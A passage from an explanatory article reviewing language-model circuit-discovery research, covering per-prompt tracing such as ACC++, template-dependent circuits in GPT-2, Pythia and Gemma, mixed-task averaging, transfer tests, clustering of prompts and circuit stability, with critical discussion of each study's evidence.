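Each term is large only if *x* has a large component along the direction *u*ₖ and *y* has one along *v*ₖ. The directions and their strengths, *σ*ₖ, come from a standard decomposition of the head's weights, so they are the same for every prompt. GPT-2 small has 64 pairs of directions per head. The amount that earlier components write along these directions changes from prompt to prompt. Because *x* and *y* are sums of those components' outputs, the researchers can calculate each component's contribution to each direction, which they call a signal.

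The method records the activations in one forward pass. It then uses integrated gradients, as EAP-IG does, to estimate how much each signal adds to the attention weight. It removes signals from the calculation, starting with those estimated to add the most, until the weight falls below a threshold, and returns the removed signals as the explanation.

Suppose a head's scores are 3 for "Kelly" and 0 for "Jack", which gives "Kelly" 95% of the attention. Three signals contribute 2, 0.7 and 0.3 to the score for "Kelly". Removing the largest lowers the weight on "Kelly" to 73%, and also removing the second lowers it to 57%. With a threshold of 60%, only the first two signals go into the circuit. A signal that raised both scores by 2 would get no credit, because the weights depend only on the difference between the scores.

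To build a circuit, the team starts with the components that directly raise the logit of the correct name and explains the attention of the heads among them. They then do the same for the heads that wrote the signals behind that attention, and so on back to the input. Every edge leads into an attention head, so the method does not trace what drives an MLP. Defined this way, GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible edges, about a third as many as in edge patching.

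ACC++ needs no counterfactual prompt, so it avoids the most influential choice in a patching study. Researchers still have to pick the threshold and the answer to trace. For example, the ACC++ team gave the open model Gemma-2 2B an English sentence in which Mary gives someone a book and a card, followed by its French translation as far as "une". The model predicted "carte" with 99% probability and "lettre" with 0.4%. The trace for "carte" includes two heads that attend from the French "une" to the English "card", but the trace for "lettre" on the same prompt includes neither.

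### Name order in one model, wording in another

Franco and colleagues ran their main experiment on GPT-2 small, the similarly sized Pythia-160M, and the larger Gemma-2 2B, using IOI prompts. They combined 15 wordings with two name orders and wrote 100 prompts for each combination. The correct answer is the first name mentioned in ABBA prompts, such as "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", and the second in BABA prompts, such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". For each model, they traced only the prompts it answered correctly.

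They then grouped the circuits without using the template labels. The distance between two circuits was 1 minus their Jaccard index, and the algorithm repeatedly merged the two closest groups. GPT-2 small's circuits separated clearly by name order. Pythia-160M's separated mainly by wording and showed little split by name order, although the two models have similar architectures. In Gemma-2 2B, circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts tended to separate, but several groups mixed both name orders and wordings. Two circuits from the same template were, on average, hardly more alike than two from anywhere in the prompt set.

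The team wrote in the abstract of the first version, from February 2026, that "there is no single circuit for IOI in any model" and that different templates systematically induce different mechanisms. The current version drops "Highly" from its title and words the conclusion more cautiously, with good reason. The evidence for Gemma-2 2B shows that circuits vary from prompt to prompt, but not that each template has its own circuit. Some of that variation may come from the tracing, since a signal just above the threshold on one prompt can fall just below it on another.

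#### Two sets of cues for one head

As each group's representative, the team picked the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in the group. In GPT-2 small, the representatives for the two name orders are the circuits of the two prompts quoted above. Both include head 9.9, a name mover, but different signals direct its attention to the right name in each.

On the BABA prompt, the correct name is the second of the pair. Four earlier heads each write a signal at "Kelly" labeled "second item in parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match.

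On the ABBA prompt, this cue would lead to the wrong person, because "Justin" is the first name. Instead, head 0.9 and two other early heads mark "Justin" with more general signals, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". Head 8.6 writes a signal for tokens that repeat or mirror an earlier element. The signals that head 9.9 receives on the two prompts point in partly opposite directions at the destination, where their cosine similarity is negative, and have a similarity near zero at the source.

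This fits the patching results of Wang and colleagues, in which the S-inhibition heads, including head 8.6, influenced the answer more through position than through the name itself. With only two names to choose from, avoiding the first position means choosing the second.

The detailed account rests on two prompts that differ in more than name order. In one, the pair work at a house, while in the other they go to a garden and the sentence frame is different. Name order is still the likely cause because the two clusters hold across 15 wordings, but prompts that differed only in name order would have made a cleaner comparison.

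The labels are uncertain too. A language model writes each one after reading the passages where the signal is strongest. For the "second item" signal from head 8.6, the published examples are mostly program code and formulas, with highlighted characters such as the "Y" in "ballY" and the "2" in "arr2". Applying the label to the second of two people is plausible, but it carries the same risk as the readings of BERT's neuron 221.

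Franco and colleagues had a second language model check the labels by using them to tell the strongest passages from random ones, where guessing would score 50%. In the first version of the paper, median accuracy was 70% for GPT-2 small, 65% for Pythia-160M and 60% for Gemma-2 2B. Labels passed a significance test for 63%, 50% and 31% of signals, respectively.

#### A cluster that comes from one extra word

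The clusters in Pythia-160M show why it takes caution to interpret a cluster. When the team compared the representative circuits for two wordings, "were working at the [PLACE]" and "were commuting to the [PLACE]", most of the matching signals ran through the same heads. The team describes the two circuits as highly similar.

In the commuting prompt, head 4.5 also acts on the second "to". Because that prompt contains "to" twice, the model may have to distinguish which one introduces the recipient. Each prompt belongs to a cluster for its own wording, but there is little reason to think that Pythia-160M finds the name in two different ways.

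### Two groups of agreement prompts

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, draw a stronger conclusion from a different method. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, where the model should prefer a singular verb after "The book on the table" and a plural one after "The books on the table". They scored edges with a variant of EAP-IG and selected a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. They used the same target size for every circuit, chosen so that faithfulness was, on average, within 0.2 of 1.

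In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits for templates in the same group overlapped substantially, while circuits for templates in different groups shared almost no edges.

The split may come from the position of the noun that each counterfactual prompt changes from singular to plural or the reverse. In nine of the 15 pairs of templates, the noun comes early, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the model has to carry its number to the end of the prompt. In the other six pairs, the noun is the last word, as in "The teachers the parent" (which could continue "likes"), so its number is already at the position where the model predicts the next word. Patching should therefore give much more weight to edges that move information between words in the first case than in the second. If this explains the split, GPT-2 small is solving two different problems,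 and there is no reason to expect one circuit for both.

The results for other tasks are harder to interpret. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues allowed 6,000 edges per circuit, nearly a fifth of the model's edges, and faithfulness still differed from 1 by more than 0.2 on average. They report that different templates activate different circuits here too, but circuits with such poor faithfulness are weaker evidence about which edges the model uses.

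In the greater-than task, every prompt has the same wording, "The [NOUN] lasted from the year 13xy to the year 13". The study defines templates by the third digit of the year. The circuits for the digits 1 to 9 form a smooth continuum, so no natural boundary separates them.

#### A circuit moved to another prompt

Wu and colleagues see this as a practical danger for researchers who try to steer a model by altering a circuit, since a circuit from one template might have the wrong effect on another. To illustrate, they ran each of two agreement prompts with the other's circuit. The scores are the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

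| | "The senators like to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parent" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The negative score may mean that the borrowed circuit drove the model in the opposite direction from the one intended, as they interpret it, or that the circuit had little effect. During the test, everything outside the circuit keeps its activations from the counterfactual prompt, here "The teachers the parents", which calls for the opposite verb form. A circuit that did nothing would leave the score at its value on that prompt, which is probably negative. The table of results omits this value, so readers cannot tell which explanation is correct. Transfer in the other direction mostly worked, and the senators prompt kept 73% of its score.

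The two circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.13, which the team calls small. They have 712 and 754 edges and share about 164, more than a fifth of either circuit. Two random sets of edges of those sizes would share about 17.

### Do sparse models merge their circuits?

A model with less capacity might have to use one circuit for all of a task's templates. Wu and colleagues tested this idea on small code-writing models that Gao and colleagues released in 2025. Most of the weights in these models are zero. One model, for example, has 110 million weights, of which only 3.7 million are nonzero.

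One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The other was to predict what follows "else" and "elif" in Python, where only "else" should be followed immediately by a colon and a new line. Circuits contained about 5.2% of each model's edges. The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits from different templates.

| Model | Quotation marks | "else" and "elif" |
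| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense model | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The dense model and the sparse one with 3.7 million nonzero weights are the fairest comparison, because they predict text about equally well. Overlap was no higher in the sparse model on either task. Among the sparse models, overlap rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but circuits for two different tasks also became more alike, so the sparsest models may just be using the same components for more purposes. The team concludes that sparsity does not solve the problem and leaves open whether any of the increase comes from merged circuits.

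The figures also show that circuits differ by degree, since two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.31 share nearly half their edges. The split in subject–verb agreement is much sharper than any in these coding tasks.

### Is a complete task circuit out of reach?

Wu and colleagues argue that different templates trigger different circuits and that the number of possible templates is unlimited, so it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task. If so, nobody can reliably predict what altering a known circuit will do on an untried template.

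The argument also depends on new templates continuing to reveal new circuits. Their clearest result gives this little support, because the agreement prompts came from up to 30 templates but formed only two groups. If the next 30 templates fell into the same two groups, two circuits and an account of when the model uses each would cover the task. Franco and colleagues likewise describe a few recurring families in GPT-2 small. Thirty templates and 15 wordings are too few to settle the question, but researchers could test it by adding templates and recording whether the number of groups levels off.

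The team also assumes that different sets of edges implement different algorithms, though different edges may compute the same thing. It reasons that because a person can handle a task like IOI with one procedure, a model that uses several circuits must contain redundant algorithms. It is also doubtful that the agreement templates all pose the same problem, since some place the relevant noun at the end and others don't.

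Even if both objections are correct, a circuit found on one set of templates is not guaranteed to apply to others, and researchers have more reason to trust an intervention when the circuits for different templates overlap heavily.

The team also proposes defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Every task circuit would then be general by definition, but the uncertainty would shift to which prompts belong to the task. The team acknowledges that there is no principled way to decide that yet.

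### Heads, edges or signals

These findings seem to contradict those of Nainani and colleagues, who needed no new heads to extend the IOI circuit to prompts that repeat the correct name, though much of the conflict comes from comparing different units.

Suppose two prompts use the same four heads, and each prompt's circuit has six edges, four of which appear in both. Two of the shared edges also carry the signal along the same direction. The Jaccard index is then 4/4, or 1, for heads, 4/8, or 0.5, for edges, and 2/10, or 0.2, for edges with their directions. One study could therefore correctly report complete reuse while another correctly reports mostly different circuits, because they compare different parts of the circuit.

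As this example shows, the index is low for finer units partly because of arithmetic. A more informative test is whether circuits from the same template are more alike than circuits from different templates. Franco and colleagues ran this test for all three units. Heads and MLPs separated the templates least clearly, edges did better, and edges with their directions did best. For example, head 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2 small's representatives with the same role but different input.

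Even heads are only partly reused. Counting only the heads that receive signals, the ABBA representative has 18 and the BABA representative has 21, with 11 shared. The shared heads include several late ones that select the name, such as 8.6 and 9.9, while most of the unshared heads are in earlier layers. Some of the unshared heads seem to substitute for one another. For example, head 3.2 on the BABA prompt receives nearly the same destination signal as head 4.7 on the ABBA prompt.

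Nainani and colleagues could not have seen this variation because they averaged over prompts with both name orders, and a circuit built from averages can include a head that matters in only one order. Their result shows that the same set of heads is enough for the new sentences, but not that the model uses all of them on each sentence.

Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages. They wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in Gemma-2 2B and in mGPT, a multilingual model. In both models, largely the same heads and MLPs were active in all four languages. But when the team compared edges with their directions, Gemma-2 2B's circuits clustered by language, which suggests that the same components carry language-specific signals.

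The team then compared each pair of languages, matching prompts by template and name order. Gemma-2 2B's circuits were more alike for languages that are closer in grammar and ancestry, while four other measures of similarity between languages showed no significant correlation. Four languages give only six pairs, and the pairs aren't independent because each language appears in three of them. Three of the four are also Romance languages, so the correlation may reflect little more than the difference between English and the other three.

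The right unit depends on the study's purpose. A list of heads may be enough to show which ones to disable to break IOI. To predict where a head will attend on a new kind of sentence, researchers would also need to know which signals it responds to.

### Choosing the prompt

Tracing each prompt separately avoids averaging two mechanisms together, but it also makes the results more sensitive to unusual prompts. An unusual prompt that would have contributed a thousandth of an average can determine the whole result when it is traced alone.

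It can also be hard to tell whether a circuit fits a single prompt. Wu and colleagues gave each agreement prompt its own circuit, and faithfulness still varied widely. On one prompt, a circuit of only 31 edges had a faithfulness within 0.27 of 1, probably by coincidence, while some larger circuits were about 80 away from 1. Wu and colleagues attribute the extreme values to prompts on which the full model's effect is close to zero. This suggests that averaging was not the main reason for the extreme scores Miller and colleagues found on individual prompts.

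Picking the prompt by a fixed rule offers some protection against selection bias. Franco and colleagues did this by choosing the most typical circuit in each group as its representative. They could trace the whole prompt set first because a trace takes 5 to 10 seconds in GPT-2 small and about a minute in Gemma-2 2B. This is much harder when people have to read each circuit.

The best-known studies of that kind come from the AI company Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for its MLPs, made of 30 million features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influence one another and the answer. A trained reader usually needs one to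 two hours to understand a graph, not counting the experiments that test it.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph runs from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to "Austin", and it also has a direct path from Dallas to "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step on that prompt.

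Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, although they call this difficult to quantify. The published examples are all successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample". They tried to choose cases before running the validation experiments, which helps to prevent bias towards cases whose experiments worked, but not towards prompts whose graphs were easy to read.

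That kind of selection can badly distort the picture of how a model works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model handles 30% of prompts by a few clear steps and 70% by something more diffuse, and that the method gives readable graphs for 60% of the first kind and 10% of the second. A quarter of the graphs will then be readable, as in the study, and 72% of those will show clear steps. A reader who saw only the readable graphs would think clear steps were the norm. The real rates for each kind of prompt are unknown. The study's quarter is also a share of the prompts the researchers thought worth trying, which may not resemble the prompts users send.

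The team describes the case studies as existence proofs, and selection does no harm there because one good example is enough to show that a model can plan a rhyme before it writes the line. But selected successes can't establish how often a model does something, so they don't support the introduction's claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate steps. The team does give a rate for rhymes, having found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the substitute model may have lacked the features that would show it.

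Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues address one source of failure in a July 2025 update, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They explain that the original graphs took each head's attention as given, so a graph could show that information moved from one word to another but not why a head attended there. This made the graphs useless for many prompts. Their extension breaks attention scores down into interactions between features at the two words, much as ACC++ breaks them down into signals.

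On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the researchers found heads that search both for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles. They label each head by its role on that prompt and generally expect it to have other roles in a broader range of text. Because the extension makes other prompts readable, the estimate of a quarter no longer describes the current method.

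Several groups have since repeated the work with other models and tools. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organizations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, published replications and extensions in August 2025. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of the original case studies using a model's own neurons instead of trained features and gets similar results. Franco and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B. Agreement between methods makes it less likely that a circuit is a product of one tool. But a replication that starts from a published prompt keeps the original selection, so it provides no information about prompts where the first method failed.

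## One circuit averaged from several mechanisms

Tracing prompts one at a time can reveal that a model handles them differently, but most studies average over the prompt set first. Averaging would be less risky if a circuit built from unlike prompts scored badly, because the researcher would then notice the problem. Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed two tasks to check whether such a circuit does score badly.

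### Two tasks, one circuit

The experiments used four tasks: IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. Addition prompts look like "10 + 50 =". Entity binding prompts list objects with their containers, and the model has to name the object in one of them, as in "The coin is in box K, the lamp is in box T. Box K contains the". Sequence completion prompts repeat a list of names and break off, and the model has to supply the next name.

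The models were GPT-2 small and the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, the team left out tasks it couldn't do well enough, so only Llama did arithmetic, and GPT-2 small did just IOI and sequence completion.

For each pair of tasks, they used EAP-IG to find three circuits: one from 600 prompts of the first task, one from 600 of the second, and one from 300 of each. Every circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. They then measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task. For arithmetic and entity binding in Llama, the scores were:

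| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, which the team takes as evidence that the two tasks use different mechanisms. The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. A researcher who thought the mixture was a single task would see two good scores and no sign of the mistake.

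This can happen because averaging lowers a strong edge's score without bringing it to zero. Suppose an edge scores 0.8 on every sum and 0 on every question about boxes. Its average over the mixture is 0.4, which is still higher than that of an edge that scores 0.1 on both, so the leading edges of both tasks get into the circuit. The faithfulness test doesn't reveal the extra edges because it patches only what lies outside the circuit. When the test prompt is a sum, the edges for entity binding keep their normal activations and do little harm.

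The team also checked where the mixed circuit's edges came from. In this example, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one, 55% only in the entity-binding one, and 2% in neither. Since all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit contains 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it matches that circuit's score. More than half of the arithmetic circuit was apparently unnecessary, which left room for a second mechanism. Across all the task pairs, models, methods and mixing proportions, 88% to 99% of a mixed circuit's edges came from the single-task circuits, so the mixture had not uncovered a new mechanism that serves both tasks.

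In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than patching everything, while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. The mixture didn't have to be even. When IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit reached 88% of a dedicated IOI circuit's score, and at 40% it matched that score. The team warns that averaging may only partly recover a mechanism that handles few prompts.

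Mixing tasks sometimes lowered scores. In Qwen, the score on sequence completion fell from 0.62 to 0.46 when half of the prompts were IOI prompts. With plain EAP, the mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding in Llama scored 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly captured arithmetic. The pattern appeared in all ten comparisons with EAP-IG and in seven of nine with EAP. It also appeared with direct patching of every edge, which was practical only in GPT-2 small.

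High faithfulness thus shows that a circuit contains enough edges for the test prompts, but not that the model uses all of them on any one prompt or the same ones on different prompts.

### Variants of a single task

Nobody would mix sums with questions about boxes by accident. A more realistic danger is that prompts for one task differ in ways that matter to the model. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the subject matter:

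| Task | Variants | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 7 | Two or three people, an extra sentence, name order, active or passive voice, names or labels such as "Person X" |
| Entity binding | 17 | Two to eight boxes, which box the prompt asks about, punctuation, letters or colours as box labels |
| Arithmetic | 5 | Two or three numbers, symbols or one of three worded questions |
| Sequence completion | 3 | Length of the pattern to match |

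For each variant, they found a circuit on 600 prompts and kept 200 others for testing. They then ran a transfer test on pairs of variants that differ in one respect. The score for moving a circuit from variant *i* to variant *j* is

shortfall(*i* → *j*) = faithfulness of *j*'s own circuit on *j* − faithfulness of *i*'s circuit on *j*.

A small shortfall could be due to the choice of test prompts, so the team estimated a noise floor for each variant by bootstrapping. They drew two random samples of 200 prompts from the variant's test set, with replacement, and recorded the difference between its own circuit's scores on the two samples. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. A transfer fails if its shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors.

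The median floor was 0.056, and the floors ranged from 0.013 to 0.219. The team excluded one pair because its floor was about 1.22. The full model and the empty circuit scored almost the same on that pair, which makes faithfulness unstable.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 | 21 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 | 101 |
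| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 | 136 |

About three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding in two models, and each circuit appears in several of these pairs. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transfer in both directions, 16 in one direction and 4 in neither.

"Failure" also covers a wide range of shortfalls. Two arithmetic pairs count as one-way transfers even though no arithmetic circuit fell short by more than about 0.03. The floors for arithmetic are so low that tiny differences can exceed them.

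### From the first box to the last

One of the largest shortfalls comes from a set of prompts that each list eight objects in eight boxes. The prompts differ only in which box the final sentence asks about. These are some of the scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Position of the box in question | Circuit found on that position | Circuit found on position 1 | Circuit found on position 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
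| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

On questions about the last box, faithfulness falls from 0.93 with that position's own circuit to 0.27 with the circuit for the first box. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results put that at 0.80.) Most of the drop happens between the seventh box and the eighth. The circuit for the last box does well at every position. A researcher who asked about only one box could therefore have found either a circuit that seems general or one that fails badly on the last box, depending on which box they chose.

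Separate evidence suggests that position does affect how models find the answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" and distinguished three mechanisms. The positional mechanism locates "pie" in the second clause and retrieves the name from that clause. The lexical mechanism uses the word "pie" itself to find the name attached to it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer directly to "Ann".

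To separate them, the team patched in the last token's activation from a counterfactual prompt, chosen so that each mechanism implies a different answer. Suppose the original prompt lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is about Tim. The counterfactual lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is about Ann. If the patch carries a position, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it carries the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it carries a pointer to the counterfactual answer, "pie".

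When Gemma-2 2B was given 20 clauses, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last clauses but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the model relied mainly on the other two mechanisms. A formula combining all three matched the model's output distributions with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is identical, compared with 0.44 for position alone. The same general pattern appeared in nine models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

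This would explain why the circuits for middle and last boxes differ. It less easily explains why those for the first and last boxes differ, since the positional mechanism is strong at both ends. Yet in Qwen, the circuits for those two positions overlap least, with a Jaccard index of 0.41, compared with 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions.

### What a failed transfer can show

Rai and colleagues suggest that one-way transfer may occur because one variant's mechanism includes the other's, or because the two mechanisms are distinct but overlap. If first-box questions need one set of edges and last-box questions need those edges plus some others, the last-box circuit will work for both. The test can't distinguish this case from two distinct mechanisms that share many edges.

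Another possible explanation is that one of the circuits is poor. On first-box questions, the last-box circuit scores 1.22 and the first-box circuit scores 0.80, so neither reproduces the model closely. The test counts this as a successful transfer because it penalizes only scores below the score of the variant's own circuit. For the same reason, Qwen's eight-box circuit passes on two-box prompts, where it scores 1.98, almost twice the model's own effect.

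Difficulty may also contribute. Qwen answers 98% of questions about five boxes correctly but only 68% of those about two. The team cautions that when accuracy differs this much, a drop in faithfulness may not reflect a change of mechanism.

The noise floor accounts only for the choice of test prompts, but a different 600 discovery prompts might also have produced a different circuit. When the team split a single variant's prompts into halves and found a circuit on each, the two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The median was 0.54 for pairs of variants that transfer both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way, so overlap hardly distinguishes these pairs from two circuits found on the same variant. The median was lower, at 0.45, for pairs that transfer neither way.

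The team treats failure in both directions as its best evidence for distinct mechanisms. In this table of the seven pairs, the score of the target variant's own circuit is in brackets:

| Model | Variants A and B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | IOI with names; with letter labels | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) |
| Qwen | IOI with names; with letter labels | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.93) |
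| Llama | IOI with names; with letter labels | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) |
| Llama | IOI with three people; with an extra sentence | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.73 (0.98) |
| Qwen | Third box; last box | 0.39 (0.93) | 0.96 (1.08) |
| Qwen | Fourth box; last box | 0.63 (0.93) | 0.92 (0.98) |
| Llama | First box; last box | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.79 (0.97) |

Some of these failures are slight. The last-box circuit is counted as failing on the third box in Qwen, but its score of 0.96 is closer to a perfect match than the 1.08 of the third box's own circuit. It scores 0.92 on the fourth box, which most researchers would regard as a success. None of the borrowed circuits does as badly as the arithmetic circuit did on entity binding.

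The change from names to letter labels is the most consistent case, since it fails both ways in all three models. But the letter-label prompts also differ in wording. They end in "gave a drink to Person", and "Person" has already appeared three times, each time followed by a letter. A model could use that pattern, which ordinary IOI prompts don't contain.

No pair failed in both directions in arithmetic or sequence completion, so a change in wording doesn't always bring a new mechanism. The evidence for arithmetic is thin, with five pairs in one model. Successful transfer also doesn't rule out a mixture. If a model uses several methods for addition and every variant triggers them in the same proportions, each variant's circuit will contain the same mixture and transfer well. This is plausible because Nikankin and colleagues, as cited by Rai and colleagues, found that language models do arithmetic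 with a collection of heuristics instead of one algorithm.

### Grouping prompts before averaging

The team's remedy, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, adds one step to the usual procedure. The researcher sorts the prompts into groups before averaging anything, then finds a separate circuit for each group. There are many possible ways to sort them. The version in the paper uses attribution scores:

1. Run EAP-IG on each prompt and keep its scores as a list, with one number per edge. The list has roughly ten thousand entries for GPT-2 small and a million for Llama.
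2. Mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the prompt's total attribution, ignoring signs. These edges become 1 and all others 0, so the list records which edges matter but not how much.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most.
4. Sort the prompts into *K* clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that puts each prompt with the nearest cluster average.
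5. Find one circuit per cluster with the usual method.

The team sorted the prompts without using task or variant labels, then added the labels to see what each cluster contained. As a control, they split the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes as the clusters and found a circuit for each group.

When the prompt set mixed several tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, in all three models. The circuits were also task-specific. In GPT-2 small, circuits from IOI clusters were faithful on IOI prompts and had near-zero faithfulness on almost all sequence-completion prompts, while circuits from sequence-completion clusters showed the reverse. Circuits from the random groups worked on both tasks, as expected from the first experiment, because each random group contained a mixture of tasks.

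#### How many clusters

The researcher has to choose *K*. For the mixtures of tasks, the team used the gap statistic, which compares how tightly the prompts cluster with how tightly randomly scattered points would. They tried every *K* from 2 to 20 and chose the smallest *K* whose gap was about as good as the next *K*'s. This gave 7 clusters in GPT-2 small, 7 in Qwen and 11 in Llama, although the mixtures contained two, three and four tasks.

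Within a single task, the rule overestimated the number of clusters, giving a median of 10 for sets that contained only two or three variants. The team therefore set *K* to the number of variants, which a researcher wouldn't know in advance. These results show how well the method can sort prompts when the number of groups is already known.

#### How well the clusters matched

With *K* fixed, the clusters separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer both ways. For IOI, 100% of prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant. For entity binding, 87% to 99% did, compared with 50% under random assignment. In both Qwen and Llama, questions about the first and last boxes mostly formed their own clusters, while those about the middle boxes were mixed together. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that the two ends differ from the middle. But in their account,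 the balance of mechanisms shifts with position and a single prompt can engage several at once, so sharp boundaries between clusters may be misleading.

The circuits gave weaker support than cluster membership did. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed the same pattern more faintly. Random groups produced a visible boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters' circuits weren't consistently more structured than those from random groups.

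Clusters can also reflect differences that hardly matter to a circuit. In Llama, sums in symbols and sums in words split perfectly into two clusters, yet each variant's circuit, when tested on the other variant, scored within about 0.03 of that variant's own circuit or above it. Two prompts of different length and wording will often have different attribution scores even if the model adds the numbers in the same way. Some divisions do agree with other work. For example, Franco and colleagues also found the rough split by name order in GPT-2 small.

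Rai and colleagues call their clusters hypotheses about mechanisms. Their method assumes that attribution scores reflect what the model does, and its results depend on the distance measure, the clustering algorithm and *K*. They also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster and what to do with clusters that nobody can describe. A sensible next step is to test a cluster by writing new prompts that should belong to it and checking whether its circuit works on them.

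### Comparing rankings of edges

Clustering and transfer tests both depend on a cut-off that decides which edges are in a circuit. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids this by keeping a score for every edge. Sun calls the full set of scores a soft circuit. For a subtask *s*, the score of edge *e* is

*c*ₛ(*e*) = average over *s* of (error with *e* patched − error with *e* intact).

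To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks all the edges by score for each and calculates the rank correlation. A model's circuit stability on a task is the average correlation between pairs of subtasks, with common subtasks counting for more. If the task can be divided up in several ways, its circuit stability is the lowest of the averages.

The main example is addition in Gemma-2 2B. Sun divided the problems by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, which gives 64 subtasks. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, they formed about five families:

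- both numbers have the same number of digits
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

One family contains problems whose first number is longer and another contains problems whose second number is longer, so swapping the numbers moves a problem from one family to the other. This split is surprising if one expects the model to treat addition as commutative. Swapping the numbers also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. This supports the idea that the model treats the two orders differently, though the experiment doesn't establish that the difference in circuits causes the difference in accuracy.

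The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there is one family, and as the threshold approaches 1 each subtask becomes its own family. Sun also plotted the soft circuits with a method that doesn't use the threshold and found the same five groups. But each soft circuit is still an average. The model could use different mechanisms for problems that require carrying a digit and problems that don't, and dividing by length would leave both kinds in the same subtask.

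Rank correlation also treats a change of 100 places the same at the top of the ranking as in the middle. Gemma-2 2B has more than 79,000 edges by Sun's count, so low correlation can come from thousands of edges that barely affect the answer. Sun partly addresses this by comparing the top 200 edges, and reports that subtasks in the same family share many of them.

A model doesn't always do better by treating inputs alike. Parentheses can't change the value of a logical expression built only from "not", "True" and "False", but they can once it also contains "and". Sun tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model phi-1.5 and found that its soft circuits changed with parentheses in both cases. Accuracy fell by 40% on the "not" expressions, where no change was needed, and was much steadier when "and" was present. A circuit's stability is therefore informative only if the researcher knows which inputs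 should require the same procedure.

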